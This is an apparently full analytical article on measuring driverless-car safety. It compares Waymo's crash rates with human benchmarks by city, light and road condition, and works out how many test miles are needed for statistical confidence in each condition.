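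| Total | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |

Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. Its rate in Austin was slightly higher, but that is based on two crashes, too few to show whether it was more or less safe than human drivers there. The intervals for individual cities are calculated from the study's counts as if the human rates were known exactly. The overall ratio depends on how much weight each city gets.

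Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco may have more to do with how human crashes are recorded than with Waymo's driving. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of recorded human crashes there (34,405 of 64,396), but only 29 percent in Phoenix. According to *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a Waymo study (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), some Californian agencies pass on only some of their crashes without injuries, or none. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting a crash, $300 against $1,000 in California. Both differences lower the recorded human crash rate in San Francisco relative to Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 0.31 per million miles, 76 percent below the human rate of 1.28. This is close to the 82 percent difference in Phoenix.

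The result depends heavily on the judgement about which crashes people would report. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved a driverless Waymo car. Counting all 372 would give 372 ÷ 49.96 = 7.4 per million miles, 1.8 times the human rate, but this would compare incidents as minor as scratched bumpers with crashes reported to police. Counting only the 25 clear cases would give 0.50 per million miles and a rate ratio of 0.12. Including the "maybe" cases therefore made the result less favourable to Waymo.

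A later study, Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), partly checks this judgement by having a language model apply written criteria to the same kind of reports. The model classed 26.8 percent as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 percent for Teoh and colleagues. If the number of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, it would be 64 × 26.8 ÷ 21.6 = 79. The rate ratio would then be 0.39 instead of 0.32, still a clear advantage for Waymo.

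Reporting rules can also create a false trend. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But in June 2025 NHTSA raised its damage threshold for reporting a crash, bringing it closer to the threshold for police reports. Only 18 percent of the Waymo incidents that Teoh and colleagues examined were possibly reportable to the police. If the new rule excluded all the others, the reported rate would have dropped from 57 to about 10 without any change in the driving.

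### Waymo's own record over 271 million miles

Waymo also publishes its own comparison with human drivers on its safety hub web page. The latest figures, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, cover 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, more than five times the mileage in the IIHS study. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault or whether that person was in its car. The table gives rates per million miles, with Waymo's first and the human benchmark second.

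| City | Miles (millions) | Any injury | Rate ratio, any injury | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.29 | 0.30 / 1.32 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.10 | 0.32 / 1.93 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.35 | 0.28 / 1.23 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.16 | 0.24 / 2.32 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
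| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.13 | 0.23 / 2.77 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| Total | 271.3 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.18 | 0.29 / 1.61 | 0.01 / 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo says the last reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. It doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare them.

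Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its highest rate is 1.7 times its lowest (0.86 ÷ 0.52), whereas the highest human benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest (6.71 ÷ 1.95). This is evidence of robustness across cities, but it also means that the rate ratios depend as much on the benchmarks as on Waymo's driving. San Francisco has the best ratio because its human benchmark is high, while Waymo's injury rate there is exactly its average.

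The hub doesn't separate rain from dry weather or night from day. Its closest substitute is a breakdown by crash type. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 for the benchmark, a reduction of 96 percent. For crashes where one vehicle ran into the back of another, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48 percent. Most rear-end crashes in the IIHS study involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo car, which may explain the smaller reduction. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91 percent below the human rate, but its rate of being hit from behind was only 40 percent lower.

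Injury rates are hard to compare because some driverless cars are empty when they crash. A human-driven car always has somebody in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had no occupants. Jang found an injury in 44 percent of the more serious driverless crashes with passengers and in 14 percent of those without, compared with 66 percent of human crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in injuries, although they probably explain some of it.

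The hub also compares crashes only on surface streets. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues extended Waymo's human benchmarks to freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, but Waymo considers its freeway mileage too small for a comparison. Its published safety record therefore has no result for freeways, from which California barred its cars in November 2026.

### Adjusting the benchmark for place and time

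Within a city, some streets are more dangerous than others. Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which often means busy central districts. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate what the human crash rate would be if people drove in the same places as Waymo. They divide the map into squares of about 1.27 square kilometres and weight the human crash rate in each by Waymo's mileage there:

adjusted benchmark = sum over all squares of (Waymo's miles in the square × human crash rate in the square) ÷ Waymo's total miles

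Suppose that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 30 percent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2. If Waymo does 60 percent of its driving in the centre, the adjusted benchmark is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. A Waymo rate of 1.1 would then be 75 percent below the adjusted benchmark, compared with 66 percent below the unadjusted average.

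Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024. It raised the human benchmark by 10 to 47 percent in San Francisco and by 12 to 20 percent in the county around Phoenix, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7 percent decrease to a 34 percent increase. Waymo uses this method on its hub.

The data for this adjustment are imprecise. Federal traffic data omit many small roads, and police records often misplace crashes, so Chen and colleagues chose fairly large squares. If the data miss some human mileage in a square, the calculated human crash rate there is too high. This error has the largest effect in the squares where Waymo drives most.

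The method works for any condition where mileage data exist for both automated and human driving. Time of day was initially a problem because the federal figures are annual averages. Chen and colleagues could adjust for it only in San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016, which changed the benchmark by −2 to +16 percent. Waymo still lists time of day among the factors its hub can't adjust for.

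A newer Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, partly fills this gap with traffic data from Inrix. It found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would have a crash rate 1.41 to 1.71 times that of the overall population. Compared with this more closely matched benchmark, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 127 million miles. Its rates of injury and airbag crashes were significantly lower in every period studied.

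These are the best published results for any changing condition, but the hour is an imperfect substitute for light, since 6 p.m. is dark in December and bright in June. The high human crash rates after midnight also include crashes by drunk and tired drivers, so Waymo's advantage then doesn't establish that its cars detect their surroundings well in the dark.

Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so snow is missing from both the Waymo and the human data. This doesn't bias the comparison, but no adjustment can extend the result to a snowy city. Because Waymo has no miles in snow, the formula gives the human crash rate in snow a weight of zero. The Los Angeles Times reported a similar warning from experts that the robotaxi record comes from limited operations in mild weather.

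Waymo argues that comparing its cars with human drivers in the same places implicitly accounts for many driving conditions. That is reasonable for rain if both groups drive in it equally often. But when Waymo suspends its service in a storm, as it did in the Bay Area in November 2026, human drivers stay on the road and their crashes enter the benchmark. Waymo would then look safer partly because it didn't drive in the storm. Waymo's safety hub gives no mileage in rain, so nobody outside the company can tell how large this effect is.

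### Two human benchmarks for San Francisco

San Francisco was one of Waymo's weaker cities in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, but it is the strongest on Waymo's hub. Most of the disagreement comes from the different crash rates they use for human drivers. The IIHS study found 1.28 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark ÷ IIHS figure |
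|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 5.2 |

A common mistake in such comparisons is to count crashes on one side and crashed vehicles on the other, since a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. That isn't the explanation here, because both sources count crashed vehicles. Three other differences matter more:

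- **Underreporting.** Waymo assumes that the police never hear of 32 percent of human injury crashes, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Teoh and colleagues make no such correction. Applying it to their figure gives 1.28 ÷ 0.68 = 1.88.
- **Weighting.** Waymo weights the benchmark towards the streets where it drives. The 10 to 47 percent increase that Chen and colleagues found for San Francisco would raise 1.88 to between 2.07 and 2.77.
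- **Area.** Waymo uses county data. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay.

After the first two corrections, Waymo's benchmark is still 2.4 to 3.2 times as high (6.71 ÷ 2.77 and 6.71 ÷ 2.07). The difference in area is the most likely reason for most of the remaining gap, because a dense city centre has more crashes per mile than the towns around it. The other cities support this explanation, since the two benchmarks differ by a factor of only 1.4 in Phoenix and Los Angeles, about what the underreporting correction alone would produce. The sources also cover different years, and the federal estimate of human mileage around San Francisco jumped by 29 percent in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be a data error.

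Waymo's benchmark is suited to estimating what would happen if its cars replaced human drivers on the streets it serves. Its weakest part is the underreporting correction, a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 6.71 to 4.56 (6.71 × 0.68), and Waymo's reduction would be 85 percent instead of 90.

Waymo's hub rate of 0.67 is 48 percent below the IIHS figure of 1.28, even though this comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo. The hub rate includes minor and alleged injuries, while the IIHS figure includes only injuries that the police recorded. The evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than humans in San Francisco is therefore strong. The size of the reduction is much less certain, because it depends on which human drivers and which unreported crashes the benchmark should include.

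### Crashes in the dark

In the IIHS study, 26 of Waymo's 64 crashes (41 percent) happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars might be worse at driving in the dark, or they might do more of their driving at night. Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by light condition, so they warn readers not to treat these percentages as the relative likelihood of crashing.

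Their counts still set a limit on how bad Waymo's record in the dark could be. The calculation starts with dark crashes per million miles of all driving:

- Waymo: 26 ÷ 49.96 = 0.520
- Humans: 241,006 ÷ 221,992 = 1.086
- Waymo's figure divided by the humans': 0.520 ÷ 1.086 = 0.48

Dividing each figure by the share of miles driven in the dark turns it into a crash rate for the dark. This gives:

rate ratio in the dark = 0.48 × (human share of miles in the dark ÷ Waymo's share of miles in the dark)

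Waymo's cars would be worse than human drivers in the dark only if the human share were more than 1 ÷ 0.48 = 2.1 times Waymo's. The same calculation for daylight, including dawn and dusk, gives 0.26 times the ratio of the daylight shares. The table shows the results if humans did 25 percent of their driving in the dark, a figure chosen only as an example:

| Waymo's share of miles in the dark | Rate ratio in the dark | Rate ratio in daylight |
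|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The first row is unlikely. Waymo says the share of its miles driven overnight is about four times the average human driver's, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. "Overnight" isn't the same as "dark", and the share may have been different before 2025, but the figure suggests that Waymo drives a larger share of its miles in the dark than humans do. If so, its rate ratio in the dark is below 0.48.

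With 26 crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.48 runs from 0.31 to 0.70. At the upper end, Waymo would be worse than humans if the share of miles humans drive in the dark were 1.4 times Waymo's.

The evidence therefore suggests that Waymo's cars crash less often in the dark than human drivers do. It doesn't show whether their advantage shrinks in the dark, which matters more for robustness. In the example, the advantage is smaller in the dark if Waymo does less than about 38 percent of its driving in those conditions, and larger if it does more.

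Wet roads are harder still to assess. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes (3 percent) happened on wet roads, compared with 5 percent of human drivers' crashes. The same calculation gives a rate ratio of 0.20 multiplied by the ratio of the human share of wet miles to Waymo's share, but the confidence interval for the 0.20 runs from 0.02 to 0.72. Waymo may also have driven a smaller share of its miles on wet roads, because Phoenix, a desert city, accounted for 56 percent of its miles but only 43 percent of the human miles.

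### What a comparison of crashes alone can establish

Before large mileage figures were available, researchers tried to compare conditions using crash reports alone. The best-known result comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which reported that crashes of automated driving systems were 5.25 times as likely as human crashes at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely when turning. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the crashes date from 2023 or earlier and the method doesn't measure crash risk.

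Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 Californian crashes of automated vehicles with five crashes of human-driven vehicles. The matched crashes happened on the same type of road, within 5 miles of the automated vehicle's crash, and at a similar time of day and day of the week. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate which features were more common in the automated vehicles' crashes, and expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds of a feature are the number of crashes with it divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's.

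An odds ratio above 1 can belong to a system that is much safer than humans. Suppose that an automated fleet and a group of human drivers each drive 1 million miles at dusk and 19 million at other times:

| | Crashes at dusk | Crashes at other times | Odds of dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 5 | 95 | 0.053 |
| Automated fleet | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The odds ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.053 = 4.75, yet the fleet has 60 percent fewer crashes at dusk than the humans. The ratio is high because the fleet is even better at other times, with 92 percent fewer crashes. In general:

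odds ratio = (rate ratio at dusk ÷ rate ratio at other times) × (fleet's dusk miles per other mile ÷ humans' dusk miles per other mile)

Comparing crashes alone can therefore show that a system's advantage over humans is smaller in one condition than in others, if both groups drive in that condition equally often. It can't show that the system crashes more than humans there. For example, Waymo probably had fewer than half as many crashes per mile in the dark as the humans, even though the odds ratio for darkness in the IIHS data is (26 ÷ 38) ÷ (241,006 ÷ 640,710) = 1.8.

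The dawn and dusk result also rests on few crashes. In the supplement by Abdel-Aty and Ding, 14 of the 548 automated crashes (2.55 percent) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89 percent of the human crashes. These unadjusted shares point in the opposite direction from the estimate of 5.25, which appears only after matching and modelling. Matching can legitimately reverse a result, but the researchers had already matched crashes by time of day, which largely determines the light, so the estimate depends on whatever differences in light remained. Its confidence interval runs from 2.55 to 10.79. For turning, the unadjusted shares were almost equal, at 10.8 and 10.5 percent.

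Abdel-Aty and Ding suggested that changing light confuses the sensors and that turning is difficult to plan. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. The same model gave an odds ratio of 0.335 for rain, based on 16 automated crashes. This doesn't prove that the cars were safer in rain, because they might have driven less in it. The wider dataset also included crashes that happened while a human was driving the automated vehicle, including 72 percent of those in which it ran into the back of another vehicle.

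The researchers called a direct comparison between automated vehicles and human drivers "still not viable" because the exposure of the two groups was so different. In their supplement, automated vehicles in California had 150 reported crashes in 5.96 million miles in 2022, or 25 per million miles, while human drivers had 0.53 per million in 2019. Comparing these rates would be misleading because companies had to report any damage at all, whereas the human figures came from a report on fatal and injury crashes.

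Jang's study is the closest later comparison on turning, and its result seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles, using their crashes from 2021 to 2024, as for human drivers. Jang doesn't regard this as a refutation, because the studies define turning differently and Abdel-Aty and Ding compared matched crashes. Jang's study also isn't a replication, and it doesn't examine dawn and dusk. The closest evidence on those comes from Scanlon and colleagues, who found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes in every period of the day they examined, though they didn't isolate the changing light.

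Jang also partly makes up for the missing mileage with a method called quasi-induced exposure. It assumes that being hit from behind is mostly bad luck and happens in proportion to how much a car drives, so the number of times a fleet's cars are hit can stand in for the fleet's mileage. Among human drivers, each two-car rear-end crash has one striking and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1. For the driverless cars, the ratio was 0.121, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23, so they were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit another car from behind.

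The ratio of times automated cars rear-end others to times they are rear-ended would be misleading if abrupt braking caused them to be hit more often per mile. The IIHS data, which include mileage, suggest that Waymo's cars are hit less often per mile. They hit another vehicle twice and were hit 13 times, a ratio of 0.15, but their rate of hitting others per mile was only 0.09 times the human rate, so the ratio underestimated Waymo's advantage. An analyst could calculate the ratio separately for darkness and daylight. A much higher ratio in the dark would be a warning sign even without mileage data, but only for rear-end crashes.

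### The mileage that would permit rates by weather and light

In the United States, companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. The IIHS study found 41 possibly reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, but could not calculate a crash rate from them. Waymo's voluntary mileage figures are better, but still too coarse for some purposes. For example, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* had to estimate the miles driven between Waymo's published totals to match crashes with mileage over a particular period.

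Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. These reports could be used to calculate crash rates for every company, but not rates for rain or darkness, because every month includes both day and night and most include both wet and dry days.

To calculate those rates, analysts would need companies to publish miles by map square, date and hour. They could then work out the light from the position of the sun and add rainfall from weather records. Waymo's cars already record their position and distance, and the company publishes its total miles in each map square, so the main thing missing is when those miles were driven. Counting miles on wet roads separately from miles in rain would also require measurements from the cars or from roadside weather stations.

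For human drivers, police reports already record the light and road surface for most crashes, but the federal mileage data give only an annual average for each road. The Inrix data show that hourly traffic estimates can be obtained. If such estimates also included the date, an analyst could separate a wet Tuesday evening from a dry one and calculate a human benchmark for each.

Crash reports must include enough detail to be matched with mileage in each condition. NHTSA removed the ZIP code from its reporting form in June 2025 and restored it that September, and companies can still redact the description of a crash. Even complete mileage data wouldn't give a precise crash rate for conditions with few crashes. With two crashes on wet roads, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Waymo's crash rate there would be about 30 times the lower limit.

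## How many miles does it take to measure safety in each category?

Waymo's two crashes on wet roads were too few to give a precise crash rate. A category may have no crashes only because the fleet has driven few miles in it. The number of crash-free miles limits how high the true rate can plausibly be, and an analyst can use that limit to work out how many miles the fleet must drive in each category.

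### What a crash-free record shows

If a car crashes with a small probability r in each mile, independently of what happened before, it completes n miles without a crash with probability (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n

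After a fleet drives one million miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles. To show that the rate is below a benchmark, the fleet therefore needs a crash-free distance of about 3 divided by the benchmark. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that occur without a malfunction, gives the same formula in an annex. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from the annex's formula.

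*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the classic statement of the problem. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death (2.996 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Waymo's driverless cars have now covered nearly that distance, 271.3 million miles, but the calculation applies only if there were no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately.

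The required distance depends on the chosen confidence level. Using 67 percent, as the example in ISO 21448 does, would reduce it to 102 million miles, while 99 percent would raise it to 422 million. The standard doesn't require any particular level. Betschinske and colleagues consider lowering the confidence level without a good reason a major threat to the validity of the result, because it reduces the distance only by raising the risk of approving an unsafe car.

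A test that permits no deaths also fails many good systems. In a test of 275 million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of passing. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22 percent chance (e^(−1.5)), and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 percent chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered fleets that have fatal crashes. If a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, it needs about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating an improvement. If its rate is only 5 percent below the human rate, it needs 215 billion.

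Larger improvements are much easier to demonstrate. For a fleet with the benchmark death rate, the probability of at most one death falls to 5 percent after 4.74 ÷ benchmark miles, and the probability of at most two deaths falls to 5 percent after 6.30 ÷ benchmark miles. A tester could therefore allow two deaths in 6.30 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million = 578 million miles. A fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would average 1.26 deaths over that distance and would pass 87 percent of the time.

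The tester has to choose the number of permitted deaths before the test starts. Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark, and the tester plans for no deaths but extends the test to the longer distance if one occurs. The fleet has a 5 percent chance of passing the original test and a further 3.00 × 0.05 × e^(−1.75) = 2.6 percent chance of passing the extended one, so its total chance is 7.6 percent. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a test in this way. Sequential tests avoid the problem by setting the rules for continuing before the test starts, but they rarely reduce the minimum test distance.

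### The distance for one category

Suppose 5 percent of a fleet's driving is in rain. To show that its death rate in rain is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive 275 million miles in rain without a death. That requires 275 million ÷ 0.05 = 5.5 billion miles in total, which would take Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars about 250 years.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so they require less driving. Waymo gives a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet needs 2.996 ÷ 0.21 = 14.3 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is lower. For a condition that makes up 5 percent of its driving, the total is 14.3 ÷ 0.05 = 285 million. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes, using Waymo's benchmarks for everything except deaths:

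| Outcome | Human benchmark per million miles | Miles needed in the condition without this outcome | Total miles if the condition is 5% of driving | Total miles if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 5.5 billion | 27.5 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14.3 million | 285 million | 1.4 billion |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 37 million | 186 million |
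| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 16 million | 79 million |

A condition that makes up 5 percent of Waymo's 271.3 million miles accounts for about 13.6 million miles. That is far more than the table shows is needed for injuries of any kind. At its average rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would have about nine in those 13.6 million miles, and the 95 percent upper limit on its rate would be 1.16 per million, far below the benchmark of 3.77. For serious injuries, 13.6 million miles are almost enough if no such crash occurs. For deaths, the upper limit would be 22 per 100 million miles even if none occurred, which is 20 times the human rate. Waymo has therefore driven enough to measure the rate of injuries of any kind in common conditions, and only the breakdown of its mileage by condition is missing.

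All these figures use the same human benchmark for every condition, which is often wrong. If human drivers had twice as many serious crashes per mile in rain, a fleet would need only 7.1 million miles in rain to show that it was safer than they are. If they had half as many, it would need 28.5 million. Waymo's benchmarks for serious injuries range from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco, so testing a condition that makes up 5 percent of miles would take about 600 million total miles at the Phoenix benchmark and 154 million at San Francisco's. It is therefore easier to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers in conditions where they do badly. A regulator that wants an absolute limit on harm would instead apply the same limit in fog as in clear weather.

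Measuring safety in combinations of conditions quickly becomes impractical. If rain, darkness and fast roads make up 5, 30 and 20 percent of driving and occur independently, all three occur together in 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.3 percent of driving. Showing that the rate of serious crashes in that combination is below the benchmark would take 14.3 million ÷ 0.003 = 4.8 billion miles of driving in total. In the earlier example with about a million cells, each cell had 162 miles on average. A cell with no crashes in 162 miles could still have a rate of 18,500 crashes per million miles.

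### Ten categories at once

Suppose a regulator tests a fleet in ten conditions and lets it drive in each one where it passes at 95 percent confidence. If the fleet is just at the limit in all ten, the probability of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95^10 = 40 percent. To keep that probability at or below 5 percent, the regulator can divide the permitted error equally and require 99.5 percent confidence in each condition. This works because the probability of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same rule for a claim that combines two estimates.

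For serious injuries, each condition then needs −ln(0.005) ÷ 0.21 = 25.2 million miles without a serious crash, instead of 14.3 million. If each condition makes up 5 percent of the fleet's driving, the total rises from 285 million to 505 million miles. The same 505 million miles cover all ten conditions. Requiring confidence in a hundred conditions would raise the distance in each to only 36.2 million miles. But if each made up 1 percent of driving, the total would be 3.6 billion miles, mostly because the conditions are narrower rather than because the confidence level is stricter.

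The stricter level isn't necessary if the regulator grants a single approval that requires passing all ten tests. A fleet that is unsafe in fog would then have to pass the fog test to be wrongly approved, and the chance of that is already at most 5 percent.

In either case, a good fleet can easily fail. A fleet with Waymo's overall rate of about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles would average 2.8 over ten tests of 25.2 million miles each, so it would have only a 6 percent chance of passing all ten with no serious crashes. Allowing up to two crashes in each condition would raise its chance of passing to 87 percent, but would require 44.2 million miles per condition and 883 million in total.

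### Using near-crashes

These distances are why researchers look for other kinds of evidence. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including accepting lower statistical confidence, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing. They call their ratings subjective, but they also explain what each method assumes, and those assumptions often fail when conditions change.

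One method is to measure a more common event that precedes crashes. Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason. Another vehicle is close behind in 1 of 5 cases, its driver can't avoid a collision in 1 of 20 of those, and 1 of 50 such collisions causes a serious injury. So 1 in 5 × 20 × 50 = 5,000 unnecessary brakings causes a serious injury. If this were the car's only dangerous behaviour, the limit of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles would permit 0.21 × 5,000 = 1,050 unnecessary brakings per million miles. A fleet could show that its rate is lower by driving 2.996 ÷ 1,050 × 1,000,000 ≈ 2,850 miles without one.

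The method requires fewer miles only if the three probabilities are known, and they may differ in the rain. If the driver behind can't avoid a collision in 1 of 5 cases on a wet road, the same 1,050 brakings would cause 0.84 serious crashes per million miles, four times the limit. An analyst therefore needs separate probabilities for each condition. If several behaviours can cause crashes, the analyst must also add up their crash rates.

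Extreme value analysis estimates the frequency of crashes from the closest near-crashes. If a fleet passes within 1.5 m of a pedestrian 1,000 times per million miles, within 1.0 m 100 times and within 0.5 m ten times, extending the pattern to 0 m gives one contact per million miles. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies by Åsljung and others that applied such a method to recorded driving. The studies' estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a conventional test, but they were sensitive to the chosen measure of danger. The method assumes that crashes are a more extreme form of ordinary near-crashes. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog may hit them without many earlier close passes. Near-crash data are therefore most convincing for gradual problems, such as following too closely on a wet road.

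Another way to use more common events is to test redundant components separately. If a camera and a lidar sensor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million. But bad weather can affect both. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air and one in ten in heavy fog, and 1 percent of encounters happen in heavy fog. Each sensor then misses 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.11 percent overall. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.2 joint misses per million encounters. Even if the sensors' errors are independent within each condition, the actual rate is 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 100 per million, which is 83 times as high, and almost all of those misses happen in fog.

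### Testing more often in difficult conditions

A fleet that normally does 5 percent of its driving in rain has to drive 285 million miles in total to collect 14.3 million in rain. Its operator can reduce the total by sending more cars to rainy places, but the fleet still needs 14.3 million miles in rain without a serious crash. To calculate an overall crash rate from such a test, an analyst has to correct for the extra rain. Importance sampling does this by multiplying each result by the condition's share of normal driving divided by its share of test driving.

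Suppose fog affects 1 percent of normal trips but half of the test trips. Each foggy result receives a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and each clear result a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If 10,000 trips, half of them foggy, produce ten crashes in fog and one in clear air, the estimated rate in normal service is:

(10 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) ÷ 10,000 = 2.18 crashes per 10,000 trips

Without the weights, the estimate would be 11 per 10,000, five times too high. The rate in fog alone is 10 ÷ 5,000, or 20 per 10,000, and needs no weighting as long as the foggy test trips resemble the foggy trips in normal service. If the operator tests in fog only on empty roads at dawn, the result is weak evidence about the rate in rush-hour fog.

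Researchers often use importance sampling in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found no study that combined it with road testing to justify a specific reduction in mileage. A real route has so many features that it's hard to calculate how much more often each combination of them occurs in the test than in normal driving. A developer also risks choosing routes because earlier failures happened there, even if something else caused those failures. However, a developer can safely leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive.

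### Simulating rare crashes

A simulator can produce millions of encounters with a child in the rain. The staged method described earlier, which restarts simulations from near-misses, can estimate very low crash probabilities. But to convert these results into a crash rate per mile, an analyst also has to know how often each scenario occurs on the road, and that information has to come from real driving.

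Many methods search for scenarios in which the system fails. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers from 2017 to 2020, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) point out that even with a realistic simulator, the tester has to choose scenarios from a virtually infinite number and justify the claim that they cover the important ones. Finding a crash in fog identifies a defect but doesn't establish how often such crashes happen, and a search that finds no failures may have missed the relevant combination of conditions.

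Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold in the literature for sufficient coverage. They also question the assumption that a car that behaves safely at two test settings will behave safely between them. Their doubt is reasonable, because autopilots in the earlier experiments passed a difficult test but failed an easier version. Simulation can make problems much easier to find, but a claim about the crash rate in a condition still requires road data to check both the simulator and how often its scenarios occur.

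### Bayesian inference from earlier evidence

In the calculations so far, each category starts with no evidence. Bayesian inference starts with beliefs about the crash rate, called a prior, and updates them with the test results. A developer with good evidence from clear weather could use it in the prior for rain, and might then need fewer miles in rain.

The choice of prior can reduce the required distance even without any earlier evidence. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives the usual distance of 3.00 ÷ benchmark. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to rates near zero and requires 1.92 ÷ benchmark. For serious injuries, this reduces the distance by 36 percent, from 14.3 million to 9.1 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge and older data into a prior.

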